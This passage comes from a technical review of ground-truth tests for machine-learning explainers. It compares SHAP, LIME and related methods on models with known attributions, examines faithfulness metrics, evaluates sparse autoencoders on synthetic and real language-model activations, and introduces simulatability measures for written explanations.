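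The main error measure is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of contributions and ignores their overall size. It ranges from 0, when the lists point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions.

| Data and performer | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| House prices, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
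| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Home-equity credit, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| Home-equity credit, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

On the random formulas, the explainers' error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on the tabular data, 0.049 on the digits (which have 120 pixels and a term for each pair a filter covers) and 0.492 on one random formula with two interactions. LIME failed to produce explanations for most of the harder formulas, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as features were added. It produced explanations for 39% of all the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP.

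Some of the failures would matter in practice. One input to the house-price network is a number calculated from the share of Black residents in each town. SHAP's estimates of this input's effect had a typical error of 0.13 times the interquartile range of the true contributions, compared with 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE, which missed the effect altogether.

An explainer's contributions add up to a prediction, so Carmichael and Scheirer could also check whether the explainers that best reproduced a model's predictions came closest to its ground-truth contributions. The rank correlation between the two measures was 1.00 for the COMPAS network but 0.20 for the credit GAM. Reproducing predictions well was therefore an unreliable sign of correct contributions, even for these simple models.

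### Why SHAP wins

SHAP's near-perfect scores follow almost directly from the definition of the key. When a performer is a sum of one-feature terms, revealing feature $i$ changes the expected output by the same amount whichever features came before it:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

Adding the average back gives $f_i(x_i)$, the entry in the key. The same holds for the total of a group that contains an interaction. SHAP's scores therefore confirm that the software computes what it should. They cannot show whether SHAP divides an interaction sensibly, because the test scores only the group's total.

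This also makes the 0.492 puzzling. The formula was $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$, and both features belong to one group, so SHAP's total should equal the performer's output. The average is the likely cause. The ratio $x_4/x_1$ grows without limit as $x_1$ approaches zero, so its average depends heavily on which records are in the sample.

The ground truth supplies no average for PDP, LIME and MAPLE, and these methods partly measure different quantities. Suppose one term is $x^2$ and the record has $x = 3$. The best linear approximation near that point is $6x - 9$. LIME would report a coefficient of 6, and multiplying by 3 gives a contribution of 18, although the true value is 9. The slope is correct, and the missing −9 is in LIME's constant. A partial dependence curve for an additive model is the true curve plus the average of all the other terms, so it can have exactly the right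 shape at the wrong height. Carmichael and Scheirer found some explained curves that followed the true ones at an offset.

SHAPR did worse than SHAP, which the paper describes as surprising. But SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, which share credit among correlated features, while the ground-truth attributions give credit only to features in the formula.

Even so, anyone who reads LIME's numbers as feature contributions will be badly wrong about these models. Carmichael and Scheirer mostly used the default settings and did no tuning, so a careful user might do better. They reply that people who don't know the correct attributions can only adjust the settings until the explanation "looks right".

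### Measuring contributions instead of deriving them

Few models are sums of separate terms, so in their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure an input component's true contribution by removing it and recording how far the output falls. This works for any trained model. For bird silhouettes and the time series traced from their outlines, they remove a part such as the beak or the wings. A table column has no value that represents its absence, so they give each column 101 possible values from 0 to 1 and lower the value by one step of 0.01.

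The table shows how similar each explainer's importance scores were to the measured ones, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE masks random parts of the input. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network. T-SHAP applies SHAP to stretches of a time series, and LORE derives local rules.

| Explainer | Bird silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
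| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| T-SHAP (better of two versions) | – | 0.424 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the Kernel version of SHAP, which came first on all of their models trained on real data. But it came fifth of six on this table and last on the time series. The time-series result may be a practical failure, since the researchers had it treat each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature and used few background examples to save computing time. The result on the table is more likely due to how the answer key was defined. A change of 0.01 is so small that the key is nearly the gradient, so the gradient method was bound to do well.

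The table's labels come from the formula $0.5\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1) + 0.25\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2) + 0.125\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$, and a record is positive when the result exceeds 0.6. For a record with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the result by 0.5, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.18. But the sine curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$, so a single step down in $x_1$ changes almost nothing, and a step down in $x_2$ has about 45 times the effect. An explainer that measures contributions from zero, as Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did here, would rank $x_1$ first and receive a lower score.

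How explainers rank also depends on the score used. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but the best result (0.932, where 0.5 is chance) on a measure of how well an explainer separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. LIME's patches separate the bird from the background, but it attributes the prediction to the wrong parts of the bird.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no explainer can be best for every kind of data. Their results are compatible with that, but part of the variation comes from defining feature removal differently for bird images and tabular data.

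### One formula, three correct keys

Even a linear model does not uniquely determine how much each feature contributes to its output. For example, $f = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ gives an output of 1.9 for the record (1, 4).

| Definition of a contribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.7 | 0.3 | $x_1$ |
| Difference from a baseline of (0, 0) | 0.7 | 1.2 | $x_2$ |
| Difference from a baseline of (0, 4) | 0.7 | 0 | $x_1$ |

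Every row is true of the formula. The coefficients give the change in output per unit of each feature. The second row divides the whole output of 1.9 between the features. The third explains why this record scores 0.7 more than one with the values 0 and 4, and $x_2$ contributes nothing because it is the same in both. If 4 is typical for loan applicants, the third row may be the most useful to an applicant who asks what set them apart.

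Coefficients also depend on units. If someone records $x_1$ in tenths, its value becomes 10 and its coefficient 0.07, so $x_2$ now has the larger coefficient. The model's output for the record and the contributions in the other two rows stay the same.

OpenXAI, a benchmark for explainers of tabular models, uses the first definition. According to Rawal and colleagues, it takes the coefficients of a logistic regression as the ground truth for every record. Their objection that one fixed vector rewards an explainer for giving every record the same explanation is correct if explanations are supposed to give contributions. Measured from zero, the record (4, 1) has contributions of 2.8 and 0.3, so the first feature contributes more, while for (1, 4) the second does. An explainer that reports both correctly will disagree with the fixed vector's ranking on one of them.

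The objection is weaker if the explanation is meant to measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. In a linear model, increasing $x_1$ by one unit adds 0.7 to the output for every record. In a logistic regression, the size of a feature's effect on the probability varies between records, but the ratio of any two features' effects stays the same, so a fixed ranking is the correct local explanation.

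Scoring explainers against the same ground truth is a problem when they measure different quantities. Carmichael and Scheirer criticize two earlier studies for comparing SHAP and LIME with raw coefficients, since SHAP values are contributions and LIME's coefficients refer to rescaled data. The same criticism applies to OpenXAI's ground truth. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue more generally that a metric can fairly evaluate an explanation only if the two have compatible goals.

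Even when evaluators agree on the correct attributions, the ranking of explainers can depend on how they measure agreement with those attributions. Rawal and colleagues compared seven explainers of logistic regressions using six measures of agreement with OpenXAI's coefficients. The measures produced considerably different rankings, and none reliably identified an explainer that assigned importances at random.

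### Giving the metrics a correct explanation

Models with known workings can also test the metrics that are meant to replace ground-truth explanations. If a metric measures faithfulness, it should give a correct explanation a perfect score. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) used decision trees to check this for four kinds of perturbation fidelity.

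They trained one tree on pictures of circles, squares and crosses against a black background, and another on similar pictures with textured backgrounds. Each dataset had 50,000 training images and 2,000 test images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the trees predicted a number calculated from how many of each shape a picture contained. To explain a prediction, the researchers marked every pixel tested on the tree's path from root to leaf and weighted these pixels by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training examples are at each branching point.

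The metrics work as follows:

- Faithfulness correlation replaces more and more of the image and correlates the change in output with the total importance removed.
- Faithfulness estimate does the same for one region at a time.
- Region perturbation replaces regions in order of importance and measures how far and how fast the output falls.
- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the actual change in output and the change that the importances predict.

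| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

The best score is 0.21 short of perfect on the black backgrounds, and the shortfalls on the textured ones range from 0.51 to 0.77. Infidelity has no upper limit, and its average doesn't show how much it varies between images. It ranged from 0 to 481 on the black backgrounds and from 3 to almost 48 billion on the textured ones.

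Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame inputs unlike the training data. Blacking out part of a picture with a black background often leaves a picture that could have been in the training set, while a black patch on a textured background produces a picture unlike any the tree was trained on. The sharp fall in the two correlation scores fits this explanation, although the region perturbation score rose slightly.

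Wang and Wang found a similar effect in a network that classifies photographs. Blacking out random, scattered pixels lowered the network's score for the correct class faster than blacking out the pixels marked as most important by Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that marks solid areas. The score fell faster still when they blacked out random pixels *within* the area that Grad-CAM had marked. The drop in score reflected both the loss of the information in the pixels and the disturbance from scattered black dots.

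But the tree experiment's results could also arise because its ground-truth explanations and the metrics define importance differently. The path shows which pixels the tree checked, but the weights on those pixels come from the training data and need not match the effect of blacking them out. For example, a tree might predict 0.9 if pixel A is bright and otherwise check pixel B, predicting 0.6 if B is bright and 0.2 if B is dark. If a picture has A dark and B bright, the path contains both pixels, and A will usually have the larger weight because it is at the root. Blacking out A changes nothing because it is already dark, while blacking out B lowers the prediction by 0.4. The weights and the changes in output then rank the two pixels in opposite orders, even though the explanation lists exactly the right pixels.

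The linear model shows how much this can matter. For the record (1, 4), setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the output by 0.7 and 1.2. A faithfulness estimate that uses these replacements gives the contributions from zero a correlation of 1 and the coefficients a correlation of −1. Wang and Wang similarly note that when a test blacks out pixels in a linear model's input, the products of weight and input pass, but the weights alone may fail. They add that there is no theoretical justification for treating any replacement value as truly uninformative.

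The maximum region perturbation score isn't necessarily 1 either, because the score depends on how far the model's output can fall. For a picture with a single square, the correct output is 0.25. If a tree predicts that value, and its output drops to 0 when the first region is perturbed and stays there, the score is only about 0.25.

The shortfalls from a perfect score are therefore weak evidence against the metrics, and the difference between the two backgrounds is stronger evidence. The experiment also tested only the correct explanation for each picture, so it does not show whether a wrong one would have scored lower, which users need to know. A metric can rank two explanations correctly without giving the better one a perfect score. Selbæk and Hammer's test did compare intact explanations with damaged ones, and faithfulness correlation nearly always scored the intact version higher.

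Models whose correct attributions are known can also reveal the weakness of using human annotations as ground truth. Wang and Wang trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits and drew boxes around the digits. The pixel with the largest contribution was inside the box every time. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits, which made it the largest contributor without altering any prediction. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of explanations whose top pixel was inside the box fell from 100% to 0%, even though every explanation was still exactly right about the classifier.

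### From transparent performers to opaque ones

The main objection to all these tests is that nobody needs an explainer for a model whose feature contributions are already known. A method that succeeds on short formulas may fail on a large network. An earlier version of Carmichael and Scheirer's paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), acknowledges that the test can identify poor explainers but cannot prove that one is faithful for all models. The 2023 paper argues that failure is still informative. Ordinary networks have more interactions and higher-order interactions than the test models, so an explainer that does badly on the test models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks.

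The reply is convincing when an explainer fails at the task it was designed for. For example, MAPLE failed to detect that a town's racial composition affected predicted house prices, and no choice of baseline would excuse that. The reply is less convincing when the failure comes from a peculiarity of the simple model. A decision tree's output is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient method will assign no importance to any pixel. This is a good reason not to use gradients on trees, but it is weak evidence about how well they work on networks with smooth outputs.

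An explainer's success on these models transfers less well to other models. SHAP is the clearest case, because its high scores depend on the explained model being a sum of terms. In a typical deep network, most features interact with most others, so MatchEffects would put them all into one group and compare the explainer's total with the network's output. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their evaluation would be "inconsequential" for such a network. It would become a test of distillation fidelity, which any set of contributions with the right total can pass.

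## Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct activations without finding the features

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word in a text. Later layers use these activations to predict what comes next. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a post-hoc explainer that rewrites each of one layer's activations as a sum of a few reusable directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept the model uses, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. Nobody has a list of a real language model's concepts, so researchers mostly judge SAEs by how well they rebuild the activations.

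### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. It gives each concept its own direction and uses only a few of them at a time. An activation $x$ is then

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is usually zero. The SAE's encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and sets most of the results to zero. The entries that result, $z_j$, are called latents. Its decoder has a direction $d_j$ for each latent and adds them up to give the reconstruction $\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$.

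The original design minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total size of the latents. Newer designs limit how many latents are active. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest for each input, BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger groups that contain it, which pushes general concepts into the smallest group.

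The training objective does not include the true directions $f_j$. As with biased interpretation in Chen and colleagues' explainer, the error depends only on the sum, and different sets of directions can produce the same sum.

### Two fidelity scores

Explained variance is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average activation scores 0.

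The other score, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

$$1 - \frac{CE_{\text{reconstruction}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

$CE$ is the model's average loss on the next token, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 10.0 with zeros and 3.35 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. But a rise of 0.35 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 30% less probability. The score is still high because replacing a whole layer's output with zeros raises the loss far more.

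Both scores resemble distillation fidelity in that they compare outputs and ignore how the explainer produced them. But a surrogate has to predict the performer's output from the input, while an SAE only has to return the activation it received. Without a limit on the latents, it could copy the activation and get a perfect score. Loss recovered also depends on the actual next words, which are true labels, and distillation fidelity doesn't use those. A closer equivalent is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, which some evaluations also report. With either measure, the performer's later layers still make the prediction, much as they did when Zhang and colleagues fed rebuilt features back into an image classifier.

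*SAEBench* (2025), the standard collection of tests for SAEs, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

### A test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching how the activations were made. A feature's recovery score is the cosine similarity between its direction and the closest decoder direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way.

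In one version of the data, all features were equally frequent. In the other, frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000 to mimic real language models, in which some features are far more common than others.

| Design | Limit on active latents | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 for every input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 20 on average | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
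| JumpReLU | Learned thresholds | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Nested groups of latents | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 0.67 of the variance. With realistic frequencies, all four explained about 0.71, so the score did not reflect that TopK had found roughly five times as many features as the others.

The features that the SAEs found were almost all among the most frequent. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Ignoring a rare feature therefore adds very little to the squared error that an SAE is trained to minimize, even if that feature is the one a researcher is looking for.

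The reference here describes the data. No language model produced these activations or used the features, so the test shows whether an SAE can find directions known to be in the data.

### Better recovery with worse reconstruction

Real features also depend on one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) simulates this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" can't be active together. Other features tend to occur together. On average, 34 features are active at once.

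The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. They score recovery by pairing each latent with a different true feature and averaging the cosine similarities. They also use an F1 score to check whether each latent is active on the same inputs as its closest feature.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. This is more flexible than choosing all the latents in one step, but the flexibility hurts recovery. With so many features in so few dimensions, unrelated features overlap slightly, and the search can use these accidental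 overlaps to reduce the error. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap by squeezing the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained *more* variance, unlike the other designs, which explained less, yet its recovery got worse.

The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features, though the regressions had the advantage of training on the true labels.

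High fidelity and good recovery can go together. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, and recovery mostly rose with explained variance. With $k = 20$, TopK scored highest on both measures (0.897 explained variance and 0.644 average similarity) and Matryoshka scored lowest (0.773 and 0.309). This result for Matryoshka disagrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. Korznikov and colleagues used the settings from their smaller experiment and allowed several features to share the same closest latent, which may account for some of the difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK in their comparison.

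Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they apply to SAEs trained on real language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data and added an oracle built with the true directions and activations. On one SAEBench score, which measures how well an SAE can remove a spurious correlation, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Another score had no correlation with recovery at its standard setting. Probing, which predicts a concept from a few latents, tracked recovery reasonably well but reached its ceiling early. Its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

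### Random baselines for explainers

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues had no known features to compare with. They instead asked how well an SAE can score if it is barely allowed to learn any. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
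- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that decide which inputs activate a latent are random and never change, although the thresholds can.

Besides explained variance, they used three scores meant to show that latents are meaningful. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can predict from a short description of a latent whether it will be active. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying its people speak French.

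| BatchTopK SAE, 160 active latents | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

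The results are a little less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the trained SAE with the frozen-decoder baseline on probing but with the soft-frozen one on causal editing, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. Across two language models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

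The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The limit therefore prevents an exact match with a real feature but allows strong alignment. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the causal editing score only fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, so most of the performance remains even when the directions can change much less.

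Causal editing also has a high baseline score. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0.000 and performed at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing presumably gets a perfect score on the second.

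In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the explainer. They trained SAEs on models with random weights and often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction. The latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while those in the trained model became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might be accurately describing the simple processing that a random network does. In that case its good score would be correct, but it would not be evidence that the latents reflect anything the model learned.

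A statistical test can also account for chance matches. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gave each of 512 active latents a fake counterpart with the same correlations but no link to the labels. The test kept the 129 latents that predicted the sentiment of film reviews clearly better than their fakes. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations, but that claim is too strong, because a latent that correctly detects place names need not predict sentiment.

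### When one direction carries almost all the variance

Explained variance can mislead even as a measure of reconstruction. Many language models produce massive activations, very large values in a few positions of the activation vector, often for only a few tokens. As a result, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance. But the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, which made up only about 0.11% of the total.

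The dominant direction also has no unique sparse description. Suppose the activation is (2, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 2 reconstructs it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 1.25, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents can use either solution.

Perturbation tests make such latents look important. Removing one of the two leaves (1, −0.75), which has a component that was never in the activation, so the language model's predictions get worse. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing them increased the model's loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50, which a researcher would examine first, had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

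Penalizing the size of the latents largely solved this. In the example, the single latent has a total size of 2 and the pair has 2.5, so the penalty favours the single latent. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. The SAEs trained with and without the penalty were therefore nearly identical on the usual measures.

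To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred. The problem was mostly absent from the two Gemma 2 models they tested. Several published collections of SAEs also avoid most of the inflation in explained variance, in some cases because their developers rescaled the activations first.

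### The same behaviour from different features

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE of the same size trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was close to the reference SAE's at 5 million activations and closer still at 25 million. Probing results also changed little.

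A latent counted as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent in the reference SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents passed after training on 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. A looser test without the cosine threshold passed 67% at 5 million, but latents paired this way could have quite different meanings. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent learned from 5 million activations responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

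More data may not bring the strict figure close to 100%. An earlier study that Delisle and Tan cite found that two SAEs trained on identical data from Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features. The models and designs differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the mismatch that Ghosh and colleagues found may come from training rather than from the smaller datasets.

If a model has one correct set of features, two SAEs that represent a feature differently cannot both be correct, so low agreement between SAEs is evidence of error even when the true features are unknown. High agreement does not prove that the features are correct, since both SAEs can contain the same error.

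### Are features linear directions?

The synthetic tests assume that every feature is a fixed direction and that features combine by addition. Real language models may represent some concepts as curves or regions instead. An SAE that fails these tests might therefore be failing at a task that never arises in real models, and one that passes might still miss how a real model works.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that their data cannot capture everything in a real network, but argue that the benchmark is a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed for features that are linear directions, so a design that fails when this is true by construction is unlikely to work when it is only approximately true. They also say the benchmark reproduces patterns already seen in real language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct activations poorly.

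The reply justifies drawing conclusions when an autoencoder fails on synthetic data, but not when it succeeds. It also holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways. This can be checked by estimating how much the other active features interfere with reading any one of them. For $m$ other random directions in $n$ dimensions, the interference is about $\sqrt{m/n}$ times a feature's typical strength. This ratio is 0.44 for the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues and 0.21 for SynthSAEBench. For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be 0.26 even with 160 active features. By this measure, the test by Korznikov and colleagues may be harder than the real task, so the lower-bound argument fits SynthSAEBench better. Both comparisons are uncertain, though, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are arranged.

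Even finding the right directions may not be enough. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that some latents matched a known feature's direction almost perfectly but had no causal effect. These latents made up 9% of the matches in an excellent SAE and as many as 77% in a degraded one.

### What the right constraint can do

TopK's 99.9% recovery is important because it came from fidelity training, without access to the true features. TopK was trained on the same data as the three designs that failed, but it used a different rule for choosing active latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on the number of active latents for every input allows fewer alternative solutions that reconstruct well.

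The limit helped even though only about 9% of inputs had exactly 20 active features. BatchTopK, which allows the number to vary between inputs, described the data more accurately but recovered almost none of the features.

No constraint could have revealed which of the lender's two matching columns the performer used, because the records did not contain that information. But the synthetic features switch on and off separately, so it is possible to tell them apart from the data. If only one feature were ever active at a time, each activation would lie along that feature's direction, and a method could read the directions off. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a version of this. It shows that when features are extremely sparse and their directions meet a further condition on how they overlap, the true features minimize the reconstruction loss. With as many latents as features,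 they are the only solution apart from their order.

For less extreme cases, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable under several conditions, one of which limits how many can be present in each data point. For two SAEs to agree in the end, the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues also requires that the best solution be unique apart from the order of the latents and that training reach it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers do not know whether SAEs learn the kind of directions for which such guarantees hold, and suggests that the usual encoder is too simple to find the right latents. A more powerful encoder is the obvious remedy, but a risky one, since the one in the Matching Pursuit result used its extra flexibility to fit noise.

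A constraint that works on one kind of data can fail on another. TopK recovered fewer than half of the features when they occurred at realistic frequencies. In models with massive activations, limiting the number of latents left the top features almost arbitrary, while limiting their size fixed most of the problem.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version on Gemma. They take this as a sign that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of that data's simplicity. That doesn't follow, because they had just shown that the same scores are poor at telling learned features from random ones. The scores therefore can't show whether TopK recovers real features on Gemma.

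## Written explanations judged by whether they help predict a language model

Language models can also explain their own answers in words, which most people find easier to read than a list of latents. But these explanations have no coefficients to compare with a formula, and they often include facts that were not in the input. Researchers therefore test whether reading an explanation makes someone better at predicting the model's answers.

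### Simulatability

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer, either a person or a second model, can predict its outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, have the observer predict the performer's answer $\hat{y}$ with and without the explanation $e$. The explanation's basic score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, e) - \text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

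If the observer predicts 70% of the performer's answers from the questions alone and 79% with the explanations, the gain is 9 percentage points. As with distillation fidelity, the observer has to predict the performer's answer even when that answer is wrong.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the answer that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees a question, the performer's answer and its explanation, then predicts the performer's answer to an altered question.

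### Uncertainty for a particular user

The gain depends on what the observer already knows. Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, make this part of the definition. The group includes Alexander Jung of Aalto University. They give each input a signal $u$ that represents how a particular user sees it, such as whether a message contains a word the user associates with hate speech. The explainability of the predictions for that user is

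$$E = C - H(\hat{y} \mid u)$$

The constant $C$ only keeps the result from being negative. The meaningful term is the conditional entropy, which is the user's remaining uncertainty about the prediction.

The formula does not require an explanation. Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues use it to train the model itself by penalizing predictions that remain uncertain given the user's signal. A strong penalty can make the model less accurate, because even a filter that flagged every message would have an entropy of zero for every user.

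We can use the same quantity to value an explanation by subtracting the uncertainty that remains after the user has read it:

$$H(\hat{y} \mid u) - H(\hat{y} \mid u, e)$$

Suppose a filter flags a message exactly when it contains a word from a fixed list, and half of all messages do. Each message comes with a note, in the same language as the message, that states whether the message contains a listed word. Three moderators who know the filter's rule read the messages and the notes.

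| Moderator | Uncertainty before the note | Uncertainty after the note | Value of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every word on the list | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Knows only the words that appear in half of the flagged messages | 0.69 bits | 0 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Cannot read the language | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second moderator recognizes a listed word in a quarter of the messages. A third of the remaining messages are also flagged, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about each remaining message, or an average of 0.69 bits across all messages. The note is accurate for all three moderators, but it is useless to the first, who needs no help, and to the third, who cannot use it.

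### Explanations that give the answer away

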